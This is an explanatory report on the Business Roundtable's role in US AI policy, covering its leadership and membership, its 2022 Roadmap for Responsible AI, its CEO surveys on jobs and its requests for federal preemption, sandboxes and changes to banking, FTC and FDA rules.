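# The Business Roundtable and US AI policy

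## What is the Business Roundtable, and which companies does it speak for on AI?

The Business Roundtable is a Washington-based association of more than 200 chief executives of large US companies. It lobbies Congress, the White House and federal agencies on taxes, trade, regulation and most other matters that affect big business. In January 2022, it published a roadmap for responsible AI. Fortune (2022) reported that the roadmap contained ten principles for companies and ten for government. The group now asks Congress for a single set of national AI rules that would override differing state laws.

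Some Roundtable members build and sell AI systems, but many more run banks, factories, shops and power companies that buy and use them. Builders and users want some of the same things from government, but not all. In November 2026, seven large users of AI, three of them with chief executives on the Roundtable's board, launched a separate council because they thought policymakers in Washington were listening mainly to the builders.

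### Origins and structure

The Business Roundtable formed in the fall of 1972, when members of the Labor Law Study Group and the Construction Users' Anti-Inflation Roundtable combined to lobby for manufacturers and the construction industry. According to its own history, it had 113 founding members and first met in Chicago on 19 November 1972, with W.B. Murphy of Campbell Soup as chair. In May 1973 it merged with the March Group, an informal body that admitted only chief executives. The merged organization kept the Roundtable's name and took on the March Group's wider range of subjects. According to the same history, the Roundtable helped defeat a proposed federal consumer protection agency in 1978, and its eight-figure campaign for the 2017 corporate tax law was its largest ever. These are the lobby's own claims about its successes, but they give an idea of the scale on which it can work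 when its members agree.

The Business Roundtable's members are the chief executives themselves, who develop policy through committees they lead. Kristen Silverberg, then the group's president and chief operating officer, said in LEADERS's *The Voice Of America's Leading CEOs In Washington* that members come to the capital four times a year to meet policymakers. Staff run the organization between meetings.

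The Business Roundtable states that its members' companies "support" one in four American jobs and almost a quarter of US gross domestic product. The jobs figure may include jobs at suppliers, so it should not be read as a count of the members' own employees. Even so, these companies' decisions about AI affect a large part of the workforce.

The Roundtable admits only the heads of leading companies, while the US Chamber of Commerce, which newcomers often confuse it with, represents companies of every size, along with local chambers and industry associations. The two work together on many issues and occasionally compete for access. The White House chose the Roundtable to lead business engagement for the US host year of the G20, the forum of major economies. That role had traditionally gone to a separate process, the B20, which the Chamber organized in the United States. Fox Business' *Business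 Roundtable to lead corporate engagement at G20* reported that the plan includes an event on 12 December 2026 at Trump National Doral, a golf resort that Donald Trump owns, with more than 120 Roundtable chief executives expected. The Chamber kept its own B20 meeting in November.

### Who leads it

Chuck Robbins, head of the networking company Cisco, chairs the Roundtable. Members elected him in September 2023 to a two-year term starting in January 2024 (Business Roundtable, 2023). That term would have ended in December 2025, but the Business Roundtable (2026) still listed him as chair when it announced its directors for the current year. In the same announcement, Robbins named "responsible AI solutions that benefit society" among the year's priorities, along with faster construction permits, the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, and workforce training.

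Business Roundtable's Technology Committee covers AI, cybersecurity and data privacy, according to the group's *Technology* page. Adena Friedman, who runs the stock exchange operator Nasdaq, chairs the committee. Lisa Su, the head of AMD, holds an at-large seat on Business Roundtable's board. AMD designs processors that AI companies use to train and run their models, so Su has the most direct stake of any director in the AI industry's growth.

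The Roundtable has a paid chief executive as well as a chair. Joshua Bolten, once chief of staff to President George W. Bush, became chief executive in January 2017, shortly after JPMorgan Chase's Jamie Dimon became chair. Chief Executive's *CEOs in the News* noted at the time that Bolten had called Trump unfit for office. On 16 September 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) congratulated Bolten on his tenure and Silverberg on her appointment to succeed him, but did not give a date for the handover. Silverberg served in the Bush White House and as ambassador to the European Union, joined the Roundtable in 2019, and became its president and chief operating officer on 1 January 2022 (Business Roundtable, 2021). She was already second in command when the group issued its AI roadmap, and nothing in her record suggests a change of course.

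### Builders and users of AI among the members

Laws and lobbying papers on AI usually separate developers from deployers. A developer builds an AI model or system. A deployer uses one in its own products or operations, as a bank does when it screens loan applications with software it bought. A company can be both, such as a bank that trains and uses its own model to detect fraud. Some companies also build another firm's model into software that they sell. Eight of these, including Salesforce, Atlassian and Docusign, formed an AI Integrators Council in June 2025. Its director told Axios (2025) that policy proposals too often lacked a "nuanced view of the AI ecosystem".

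A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models that qualify change as the technology advances. Legislators need a more stable definition, and California's frontier AI law, as enacted in 2025, counts a general-purpose model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Only a small number of companies train models on that scale, and a company does not become a frontier developer just by using one.

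Several large developers have ties to the Roundtable. The Business Roundtable has member pages for the chief executives of Microsoft, *Satya Nadella*, and Amazon, *Andy Jassy*. Google names the Roundtable in its 2025 list of the trade associations and other groups that receive the largest contributions from its US public policy team. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia have no seat on the 2026 board, but their chief executives could still be ordinary members, like those of Microsoft and Amazon, which also have no board seat.

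The board itself, which Business Roundtable's *Policy Perspectives* list dates to 9 January 2026, gives a fair idea of who sets the group's priorities. Besides Bolten it consists of 26 company heads:

| Line of business | Companies on the 2026 board |
|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Nasdaq, Visa, TIAA, Travelers |
| Manufacturing and shipbuilding | General Motors, Cummins, Otis, Rockwell Automation, Eastman Chemical, HII |
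| Retail, food and farming | Home Depot, Tractor Supply, PepsiCo, McCormick, Land O'Lakes |
| Energy and construction | Exelon, ConocoPhillips, Bechtel |
| Medicines and animal health | Eli Lilly, Zoetis |
| Computing and network hardware | Cisco, AMD |
| Hotels and delivery | Hilton, FedEx |

None of the 26 companies represented on the board is known chiefly for selling a frontier model. Two supply hardware on which AI runs, and for the purposes of AI policy the other 24 are mostly deployers. The board is not a random sample of the membership, so this ratio may not hold across all 200 or more companies. In *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) examined the policy positions of the five major developers they judged most vocal: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Even if all five belonged to the Roundtable, along with Amazon and Nvidia,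 they would make up less than 4 percent of the members, so deployers outnumber frontier developers by a wide margin. These counts don't show how much influence each side has when a committee drafts a position on AI, and a developer with a large policy staff may well have more than its single seat suggests.

### Where their interests agree and where they part

The two sides largely agree on some questions. A retailer that uses one AI system in forty states and a developer that sells the same system in all fifty would both rather follow one set of rules than many. Both also lose if the public turns against the technology. These shared interests help explain why an association with such a mixed membership can take firm positions on AI.

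Liability is harder to agree on. Suppose a model that a bank bought wrongly rejects loan applicants from one ethnic group more often than others. The developer will argue that the bank chose how to use the model and made the lending decisions. The bank will answer that it could neither see the training data nor alter the model, and that the developer, which could do both, should pay at least part of the damages. A law that requires one of them to test for bias shifts the cost toward that company. Members of an association that includes both developers and deployers can easily agree that total liability should be small, but it is much less clear how they would divide what remains.

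Two further conflicts became public on 19 November 2026, when America's AI Deployer Council launched. Its seven companies are FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, John Deere, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer and United Airlines. The group complained in an open letter that policymakers had so far left corporate America out of their discussions of AI, as Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios in *JPMorgan, GM, Pfizer want bigger say in AI policy*.

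The council's adviser John Bailey gave Mills the example of incident reports. When something goes wrong with a model, Bailey said, its developer has to inform regulators but not the businesses that use it. Yet a business may be using the same model in a payment system or a factory, where it has to manage a risk it does not know about. Developers have reasons to keep such reports confidential. Details of an unrepaired weakness can help an attacker, and a notice to thousands of customers will not stay secret for long. These are reasons not to publish everything at once, but they are much weaker reasons not to warn the operator of a critical system confidentially.

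Bailey also raised the sudden withdrawal of a model, which he compared to a "kill switch". If a safety problem appears after release, switching the model off everywhere may be the quickest way to contain it. But a company that has built the model into an essential process then loses that process without warning, which creates a new danger. An airline that schedules its crews with the model would want notice and a tested substitute, while a regulator who fears serious misuse may think any notice is too long. Both positions involve safety risks, so the disagreement is not only about who bears the cost. Mills's report cites no case in which an undisclosed incident or an abrupt withdrawal harmed a deployer, so the argument is still hypothetical.

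The complaint about exclusion has some basis in recent events. In late September 2026, the White House and six companies agreed on safety commitments centered on independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All six make AI models or the chips that run them, and none signed as a deployer.

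The complaint is much less convincing, though, as a statement about access to Washington in general. The chief executives of three of the council's seven companies sit on the Roundtable's 2026 board: Mary Barra of General Motors, Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase and Raj Subramaniam of FedEx. Barra and Dimon are former chairs of the Roundtable, and Subramaniam leads its Infrastructure Committee. These companies lacked a place in the talks on frontier safety, which is a narrower grievance.

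The council's existence also does not show a break with the Roundtable. Mills does not mention the Roundtable, and large companies routinely belong to several lobbies at once. Perhaps a council made up only of companies that deploy AI can press demands on developers, such as a duty to share incident reports, more freely than an association whose members include Microsoft and Amazon. This is an inference from the membership, and neither Bailey nor the letter, as Mills quotes them, gives it as the reason for the council. Dimon was already organizing AI users through another channel. Retail Banker International, citing Reuters, described an effort that began in July to connect more than 40 companies with the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, a group that JPMorgan helped establish.

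### How one law overrides another

Developers and deployers both want a single set of rules, which depends on federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law on the same subject. The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Congress can specify in a statute which state laws it displaces. Courts can also find preemption without such a clause, for example because a company could not obey both laws at once.

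How much authority states lose depends on the federal law's wording. The law may set a floor, a national standard that every state must meet but may exceed, or a ceiling, which overrides stricter state laws on the subject. Congress could also impose a moratorium, a fixed period in which states may not enforce their AI laws, whether or not a federal standard replaces them.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. A federal statute could end that influence if its preemption clause is broad, but a narrow clause might leave the law in force.

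Government documents differ in legal force. A statute is a law that both houses of Congress pass and the president signs, or that Congress enacts over a veto. It can bind companies and displace state law, and it lasts until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It might direct the Justice Department to challenge a state law in court, but it cannot cancel that law, and the next president can quickly revoke the order. A request for information (RFI) is weaker still. A federal agency uses one to put questions to the public before it makes policy, and anyone may reply, including a trade association. The replies bind nobody, and the agency can ignore them. They are useful mainly as evidence of what a lobby wants, because a lobby that replies has to put its requests in writing.

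## What has the Roundtable told companies to do with AI, and what do its members say about use and jobs?

The Roundtable released its Roadmap for Responsible Artificial Intelligence on 26 January 2022, together with its advice to government. The Roadmap is voluntary. Meyer and Murray (2022) noted in *Why the Business Roundtable just released new guidelines for ‘responsible’ A.I* that advising companies on how to adopt AI was new for the group.

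### The Roadmap and its ten principles

Julie Sweet, chief executive of the consulting firm Accenture, led the work. Discussions among the chief executives began in July 2021 and took about six months. Sweet told Kahn (2022, *CEOs of America's biggest companies detail how to achieve 'responsible A.I.'*) that 61 chief executives from 18 industries helped directly with the drafting, and that the group consulted its other members through surveys and workshops. Asked whether any company had objected, Sweet told Murray, "Not to my knowledge." The text is not binding, which makes agreement among more than 230 companies easier to reach.

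The principles serve three goals. In the Roundtable's words, AI systems should be "trusted and inclusive", "effective, safe and secure", and subject to "accountable governance". The titles used below, some of them shortened, come from Forrester's *Navigating The Business Roundtable’s Roadmap For Responsible AI*, a commentary by a market research firm. The explanations draw on Fiddler AI's *Business Roundtable’s 10 Core Principles for Responsible AI*, a summary by a company that sells model-monitoring software, and on a letter that the Business Roundtable (2023) sent to the White House science office in July 2023.

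| Principle | What a company should do |
|---|---|
| Innovate with and for diversity | Choose people with varied professional and personal experience to build and oversee AI |
| Mitigate the potential for unfair bias | Add safeguards wherever a system could seriously harm people because of traits such as ethnicity or gender |
| Design for transparency, explainability and interpretability | Explain, where possible, how a system gets from inputs to outputs, and tell people when they are talking to a chatbot |
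| Invest in a future-ready AI workforce | Work out which tasks AI will change or eliminate, and retrain employees whose jobs change |
| Evaluate and monitor model fitness and impact | Test a model for its intended use before release, and keep checking it afterward |
| Manage data collection and data use responsibly | Train models on varied, suitable and well-labeled data, and correct for human bias in them |
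| Design and deploy secure AI systems | Protect models from attackers, and protect the sensitive data that went into them |
| Encourage a companywide culture of responsible AI | Get staff at every level, from executives to model builders, to think critically about risk |
| Adapt existing governance structures | Add AI to the work of the risk, compliance and ethics teams |
| Operationalize AI governance throughout the organization | Give AI governance a budget, staff and clear responsibilities |

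### Putting two principles into practice

Suppose a bank that screens loan applications with AI wants to follow the principle on unfair bias. A refusal can keep someone from buying a home, so this is one of the "high-consequence" uses for which the Roundtable recommends safeguards. The bank would check whether its training data leave out some groups or reflect past prejudice. It would run the model on past applications, compare the results for different groups and correct any bias it found. After launch, it would repeat the test regularly because applicants and the economy change.

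It is difficult to decide what to compare. Forrester counts more than 20 mathematical definitions of fairness, some of which conflict. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 600 in group A and 400 in group B would repay. A perfectly accurate model would approve exactly those people. The groups would be equal by one measure, because nobody who would repay is refused, but the bank would approve 60 percent of group A and only 40 percent of group B. To approve half of each group, it would have to turn away 100 applicants from group A who would repay and lend to 100 in group B who would default. A bank could choose either definition and still claim to follow the principle.

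Internal governance is easier to put into practice. A retailer might form a committee from its legal, security, personnel and engineering departments and require managers to register every AI system with it. Anyone proposing a customer-service chatbot would have to name a responsible manager and rate the risks before the committee voted. That manager would make sure the chatbot identifies itself as a machine, report errors and complaints every month, and switch the chatbot off if these passed an agreed limit. Such a committee will achieve little if it cannot stop a product that senior managers want to launch. The Business Roundtable wrote in its July 2023 letter that members were already setting up ethics and governance committees across departments, but it did not state how many had done so.

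### What the Roadmap leaves out

Kahn credited the Roundtable with adding guidance on how to carry out each of its principles, which many corporate statements on AI ethics lack. For example, it said companies should always tell users when they are dealing with software such as a chatbot, a clear rule that an outsider can check. But it named no technique for explaining a model's outputs, and Kahn thought some ethics advocates would have wanted a more prescriptive document. Forrester praised the principle on diversity as "refreshingly prescriptive" but called others, including the one on bias, "too vague or incomplete to be useful".

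Forrester also complained that the Roundtable had overlooked privacy, testing and the risks of buying AI from other companies. The complaint about testing seems overstated, because one of the ten principles is about evaluating models. The complaint about purchases is more serious for an association whose members are mostly deployers. The Roundtable does want deployers to receive enough information and training to use a system responsibly, but Forrester also wanted buyers to investigate their suppliers. A bank that relies on what its supplier discloses may not discover a flaw in a system until after it has used that system to refuse loans.

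The larger gap is in enforcement. In its launch announcement, the Business Roundtable (2022) described the principles as ones "for businesses to consider". It did not mention a duty to report on progress, an outside audit or a penalty for companies that ignore the principles, either there or in its later letters about the Roadmap. Murray said the group "has no enforcement tools", but still thought it good that chief executives were considering the social effects of AI before adopting it widely. A trade association cannot fine its members, but it could ask them to publish a yearly account of what they have done.

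The Roundtable gives practical reasons for keeping the principles loose. In June 2023, the Business Roundtable (2023) told a Commerce Department agency that there is "no single approach or simple prescription" for responsible AI. It argued that each organization should choose safeguards that suit its industry, its uses of AI and the rules that already apply to it. Technical standards can also go out of date quickly. In a letter to two senators the following month, the Business Roundtable (2023) compared the Roadmap to the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that is also voluntary.

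This argument is persuasive about methods. A good test for a fraud detector would be useless for a factory robot, and a detailed rule written in January 2022 would have predated ChatGPT. But the argument is much less persuasive as a reason for saying nothing about results. The bank in the example could choose its own measure of fairness and still publish the measure and its model's score.

### "AI Innovation at Work"

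A year after the Roadmap, the Business Roundtable (2023) released "AI Innovation at Work: Putting Principles into Practice", a report on how ten members were applying it. The ten were Accenture, Booz Allen, Dell Technologies, GM, Honeywell, IBM, Johnson Controls, SAP, SAS and Visa.

The Business Roundtable retold two of the cases in its July 2023 letter. Visa uses AI to estimate the fraud risk of each payment on its network in real time, so it can stop a suspicious transaction before the money moves. Dell works with factory managers to find points on a production line where machine learning could help. The AI system does the repetitive work of flagging defects, and employees analyze them. According to the Roundtable, this improves quality and raises output without making the work more stressful or less satisfying.

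These are the companies' own accounts, relayed by their lobby. The letter gives no figures for legitimate payments that Visa's system blocked by mistake, or for the number of inspectors before and after Dell's system was introduced. The ten companies are less than 5 percent of the membership, and several sell AI products or advice on AI. Their cases show that some members have working systems that fit the principles, but not how many members changed a product because of the Roadmap, or whether Visa would have built its fraud detector anyway, which seems very likely given what fraud costs it.

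### The 2019 precedent

The Roundtable made a similar but larger promise in August 2019, when 181 of its chief executives signed a Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation, committing themselves to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Since 1997 the group had held that companies exist principally to serve their shareholders, so the statement looked like a major change. On its AI page, the Roundtable wrote that the 2019 principles "can help set the standard" for developing and deploying AI responsibly.

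For *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School asked the signatories' companies who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 companies that replied, 47 indicated that their board had not approved it. Boards normally vote on major changes of direction, so Bebchuk and Tallarita inferred that the chief executives did not regard the statement as a major change. Most of the companies did not reply, and those that did may not be typical.

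Their second study, *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022), uses the companies' own documents, so it does not depend on who chose to answer. Shareholders had submitted more than 40 proposals about putting the statement into practice. Most of the companies responded that signing it did not require them to change anything, and none accepted that it did.

Defenders have two replies. One is that a company that already treated its workers and suppliers well had nothing to change, and its chief executive needed no board vote to describe existing policy. The other is more basic and comes from Colin Mayer, an economist at Oxford. He argued in a published comment on the 2020 article that the supposed conflict between shareholders and everyone else is a misconception, since a company can commit itself to earning profits by solving other people's problems. Both replies may be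 right about particular companies, but if the statement only described what signatories already did, it gave the public no new protection.

The same doubt applies to the Roadmap, though perhaps less strongly. Some of its principles are specific enough for outsiders to notice a breach, such as a chatbot posing as a person. Others, such as securing models against attackers, serve a company's own interests. The doubt is greatest where following a principle costs money and only the company can tell whether it complied, as with bias testing. A researcher could follow Bebchuk and Tallarita's approach and ask members whether their boards adopted the principles and whether their companies ever delayed or withdrew a product because of them.

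### What the chief executives report about jobs

The Roundtable has surveyed its members every quarter since late 2002 for its CEO Economic Outlook Survey. The releases for the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first and third quarters of 2026 contain no question about AI. The chief executives answer three standard questions, on their company's sales, US capital spending and US employment over the next six months. Every fourth quarter the Roundtable adds a question about the greatest cost pressure.

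The employment answers are still useful as background. They come from Business Roundtable's *CEO Economic Outlook Index* for the fourth quarter of 2025, when 164 chief executives responded, and the first quarter of 2026, when 169 did. The release for the third quarter of 2026 has 174 responses and repeats the second-quarter results.

| Survey | Expect more US jobs | No change | Expect fewer US jobs | Hiring index | Capital spending index |
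|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 26% | 40% | 35% | 41 | 79 |
| Q1 2026 | 32% | 36% | 32% | 50 | 91 |
| Q2 2026 | 30% | 40% | 30% | 51 | 93 |
| Q3 2026 | 36% | 37% | 28% | 58 | 96 |

The Roundtable calculates each index by subtracting the percentage of chief executives who expect a decrease from the percentage who expect an increase, then adding 50. A reading above 50 means that more companies plan to grow than to shrink, but the total number of jobs could still fall, because a company that plans to hire 50 people counts as much as one that plans to dismiss 5,000.

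In December 2025 the Roundtable's Joshua Bolten said AI was greatly increasing capital spending and productivity, while unpredictable tariffs were raising costs. For three quarters in a row, more members had planned to cut jobs than to add them, and the average for those quarters was the lowest since the Great Recession. Bolten cited both AI and tariffs as context for the weak hiring plans but did not estimate how much was due to either.

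By June 2026, the capital spending index was 42 points above the hiring index, the widest gap since 2005, according to Axios' *CEO sentiment climbs to highest in 18 months* (2026). Axios linked the gap to the AI boom, in which companies were investing heavily without creating the jobs that usually come with such strong business conditions. In *CEO confidence in the economy at a 4-year high*, Brown and Irwin (2026) described this as a bet that AI and other new technology could bring growth without many more workers.

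That interpretation is plausible, but the survey cannot confirm it. A company may put off hiring because of tariffs or high energy prices and still buy equipment. Between the end of 2025 and September 2026, the hiring index also rose by 17 points, as much as the capital spending index. If AI investment were simply replacing workers at these companies, hiring plans should have weakened as spending grew. But the hiring index covers only plans for the next six months, and it was still slightly below its long-run average of 61.

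The Roundtable itself is optimistic about AI's effect on jobs. In the introduction to "AI Innovation at Work", it wrote that the best AI applications work by "augmenting—not replacing" human abilities and decisions. The Roadmap, however, advises companies to determine which tasks AI will eliminate.

An October 2026 survey from outside the Roundtable suggests that companies will cut jobs and hire at the same time. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG surveyed 400 American chief executives, and nearly nine in ten expected to hire more workers (International Business Times, *Nearly 9 In 10 CEOs Expect To Hire More Workers Despite AI*, 2026). Lichtenberg's *KPMG's CEO on why AI safety isn't another Y2K* (2026) reports that 53 percent were planning reductions in some areas and 86 percent were redesigning roles, career paths and team structures. If these percentages cover the same respondents,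 about four in ten or more must expect both to hire and to cut. A company can then truthfully report that it is growing while some of its employees lose their jobs, and how those employees fare depends largely on whether they can move into the new roles.

KPMG's figure for hiring is far higher than the 36 percent of Roundtable members who expected to add US jobs within six months. Differences in the questions, the time horizon or the size of the companies could explain much of the gap. Both surveys record what executives intend, and executives have good reason to sound hopeful in public about employment.

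### Training for work with AI

The Roundtable's main response to disruption is training. Bolten said in June 2026 that member companies were investing in programs to help their employees succeed "as AI and other forces reshape the workforce." He gave no figures for spending or the number of people trained.

The Roundtable also runs workforce programs, but none is mainly about AI. Its website lists eight corporate initiatives, none with AI in its name. The closest is probably the Workforce Partnership Initiative, in which chief executives work with colleges in nine US regions to fill jobs in fields such as cybersecurity, data analytics and the skilled trades, according to the Roundtable's *Corporate Initiatives* page. These skills are useful in companies that adopt AI, but preparing people for vacancies is different from retraining workers whose work AI now does. In August 2026 the Roundtable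 also released cybersecurity resources "for the AI Era", according to its *All Press Releases* page.

AI was a much larger part of the group's annual workforce event in Washington on 15 September 2026. Business Roundtable's *CEO Workforce Forum* (2026) called the current change "one of the most significant workforce transitions in a generation". The chief executives of Rockwell Automation and the trucking company J.B. Hunt were due to discuss how to prepare employees for it, and AT&T's chief executive was to appear with an employee who had built new skills at the company. Economists from Goldman Sachs and the payroll company ADP were to open the day with a session on AI's effect on work, including why "stronger data are essential". The Roundtable could supply some of that data by adding a question on AI to its quarterly survey, which already includes a question on costs every fourth quarter.

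## What federal rules for AI does the Roundtable want?

The Roundtable wants few new federal rules for AI, and it wants them to cover particular uses of AI rather than the technology as a whole. It took this position in January 2022, when it published ten recommendations for government alongside its Roadmap for companies, and has held it under two presidents. Since 2025 it has also asked agencies to change specific rules and supported some disclosure requirements for frontier models.

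### From the 2022 recommendations to the AI Action Plan

According to Business Roundtable's *Policy Recommendations for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022), government should tailor its rules to specific uses "rather than broadly regulating any technology or application outright". The Roundtable wants agencies to check existing law for gaps before writing new rules, and to fill those gaps by extending old rules where they can. It also wants enforcement to give credit for good-faith efforts to comply and concentrate on "bad actors". Half of the recommendations concern international coordination, education and training.

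The Roundtable also proposed safe harbors, which protect a company from penalties if it meets certain conditions. It did not explain how one would work for AI, but its framework for a national privacy law contains an example. Under that framework, an industry group could write a code of conduct and submit it to a federal agency. If the agency approved the code and an independent assessor confirmed that a company followed it, the company would be presumed to comply with the law. The framework also rules out a private right of action, which would let individuals, and not only public officials, sue a company for breaking the law.

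In its July 2023 letter to the White House science office, the Business Roundtable (2023) repeated its case for use-specific rules and accepted that riskier uses deserve deeper reviews and stricter internal governance. It was more cautious about legal duties to prevent bias and wanted government guidance before any requirements. A lending model that never sees an applicant's ethnicity can still discriminate through a proxy such as a postal code, and companies had no settled method for correcting this.

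President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. In a statement that day, the Business Roundtable (2023) thanked the administration for its attention to AI and asked policymakers to work closely with business, but took no position on the reporting requirement. The order also directed NIST, the federal standards institute, to write several guidelines. In its *Response to Request for Information Related to NIST’s Assignments* (2024), the Roundtable asked NIST to adapt the guidelines to particular uses or types of AI where appropriate, and to take the time the work needed despite the order's deadlines. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

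The Business Roundtable also released white papers on AI risk, American leadership and synthetic content, meaning text, images, sound or video that AI generates. The release and the summary page, Business Roundtable's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Recommendations*, are undated, but the papers mention the US AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in November 2023, and they were online by April 2025. The Roundtable asked policymakers to define "high-risk" by the likely results of using AI in a specific setting, rather than apply the label to whole sectors. It wanted Congress to write into law and fund both the AI Safety Institute and the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data. It also wanted anyone facing a penalty for harmful synthetic content to have a chance to correct the problem.

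In March 2025, the Business Roundtable sent the Trump administration its suggestions for an AI Action Plan. It asked for voluntary standards, faster permits for data centers and a bigger role for business in export controls. It proposed a standing board of business representatives with security clearances, who would learn why the government wanted to restrict a technology and explain what the restriction would cost. In July, the Roundtable praised the finished plan's work on infrastructure, permits, training and "clear frameworks", as quoted in the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025).

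### The eight criteria

In September 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP, 2025) asked the public which federal rules needlessly hold back AI. Business Roundtable's October reply, *Response to Request for Information on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence*, is the fullest account of the rules it wants. The Roundtable says that the country does not need a comprehensive AI law, and that Congress, regulators and the president could instead adopt "targeted guardrails" where appropriate, together with broad preemption of state AI laws.

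The Roundtable wrote that a lack of rules and guidance can impede innovation, because companies then spend time and money working out whether they are breaking the law. Rather than asking only for less regulation, it proposed eight criteria for any rule on AI. The examples in the table are not the Roundtable's own.

| Criterion | What the Roundtable asks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context-specific | Regulate a defined use, not a model or algorithm | A rule for AI in lending, not for all language models |
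| Risk-based | Address "real-world, demonstrable risks" in high-risk uses | Strict rules for medical diagnosis, none for spell-checking |
| Adaptive | Set the result that a company must achieve, not the method | A maximum error rate instead of a prescribed test |
| Clear | Tell each company in the supply chain what it must do | Separate duties for a model's developer and the bank that uses it |
| Proportional | Match enforcement to the circumstances and focus on bad actors | Heavier penalties for deliberate fraud than for an honest mistake |
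| Universal | Apply the same rules to companies of every size | No exemption for a start-up whose product is equally risky |
| Coherent | Avoid duplicating rules that already govern an industry | No second safety review for a device that a health regulator has reviewed |
| Consistent | Standardize rules within and between industries where appropriate | One definition of "high-risk" for several agencies |

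Some of the criteria are hard to satisfy together. If a regulator tailors each rule to a particular use, the rules will be less consistent with one another. The adaptive criterion also leaves the regulator with a difficult choice, because a law that requires fair lending results without prescribing a method must still specify which of several conflicting measures of fairness to use.

The universal criterion is the most open to suspicion of self-interest, since the Roundtable's members all run large companies. The Roundtable argues that a size limit gives companies near it a reason not to grow, and that a need for exemptions suggests a rule is too burdensome. But compliance often has fixed costs, and a rule that a bank's legal department can handle may ruin a company with ten employees. California's frontier AI law would fail this criterion because it places extra duties on frontier developers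 with annual revenue above $500 million.

The Roundtable does want some new prohibitions. Its *Enhancing Trust in Digital Spaces* urged policymakers to "enact and enforce" safeguards against deceptive content made with AI. The Roundtable's October 2025 proposal would ban people from knowingly deceiving the public with someone's image, voice or likeness. This ban fits the criteria well because it would punish the person who deceives without restricting the software.

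### The case for sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product under an agency's supervision while the agency relaxes one or more rules. The Roundtable has supported the idea since 2022 but explained how it should work only in October 2025. A company would apply for a waiver or modification of a specific rule. The agency would base its decision on whether the rule is consistent with the AI Action Plan's goal of advancing American innovation and leadership. During the test, the agency would record what it learned and use this to improve its rules. It would also need a plan for bringing the company into full compliance, so that the product could stay in use.

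A company mainly gains speed and legal certainty, because it does not have to wait for an agency to rewrite a rule and has explicit permission if someone later challenges the test. The agency sees how the product performs before it changes the rule for everyone.

The weakness of the sandbox proposal is its test for granting a waiver, which concerns innovation and not the safety of the people who take part. The Roundtable said a sandbox should keep the "essential protections" of current rules, but it did not say who would identify them. It also did not propose compensation for anyone harmed during a trial.

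### Three requests to regulators

The October response also listed existing rules the Roundtable wanted agencies to change. One was SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on "model risk" from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Model risk is the danger that a bank loses money or harms customers because a quantitative model is wrong or misused. The guidance advises banks to test models, have independent staff check them, and monitor them in use.

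The Roundtable asked the Federal Reserve to clarify that SR 11-7, its model-risk guidance, does not apply to generative AI, which produces content, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The guidance would still cover a bank's statistical model for predicting loan defaults, but not an AI agent that investigates suspicious payments. The Roundtable's stated aims were wider adoption and lower compliance costs. It did not explain why these systems need less checking than older ones. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025) disagreed in its own comments to OSTP, writing that the principles in the guidance "should apply to banks’ adoption of AI" and asking regulators to clarify how.

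On 17 April 2026 the banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that the new version excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The Roundtable therefore got the exclusion it wanted, but this matters less than it seems because the new guidance is not binding and the OCC will not criticize a bank for departing from it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell also noted that banks' general duties to manage risk still cover these tools. American Banker's commentary *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complained that bankers must now sort out many questions about agentic AI themselves. This is an awkward result for the Roundtable, which had asked for clarity. It may not last, since the agencies plan a request for information on banks' use of AI.

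The Roundtable also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to modify or set aside a consent order against Rytr, a company that sells AI writing tools. The FTC had sued Rytr in September 2024, and the order, which settled the case, banned the company from offering AI services likely to help users write false or misleading product reviews. The Roundtable feared that other companies could become liable for a customer's fraud even if they did not know about it and had not designed their tools for it.

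The FTC set the order aside on 22 December 2025. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, the commission concluded that the facts in its original complaint did not amount to a violation. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) quotes the commission's view that condemning a service merely because someone could misuse it is inconsistent with the law. That argument is sound for a general tool such as a word processor, but less convincing for a service that writes reviews if its maker has good reason to expect that many customers never used the products they are reviewing. The Roundtable's letter may have had little effect, because the AI Action Plan had already directed the FTC in July to review such orders.

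The Roundtable's request to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was about predetermined change control plans. Suppose a company develops software that finds tumors in scans and expects to retrain it for new scanners. When it applies to sell the software, it can describe the planned changes and how it will test them. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that if the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those updates without a new application for each one. Any change outside the plan may still need a fresh review.

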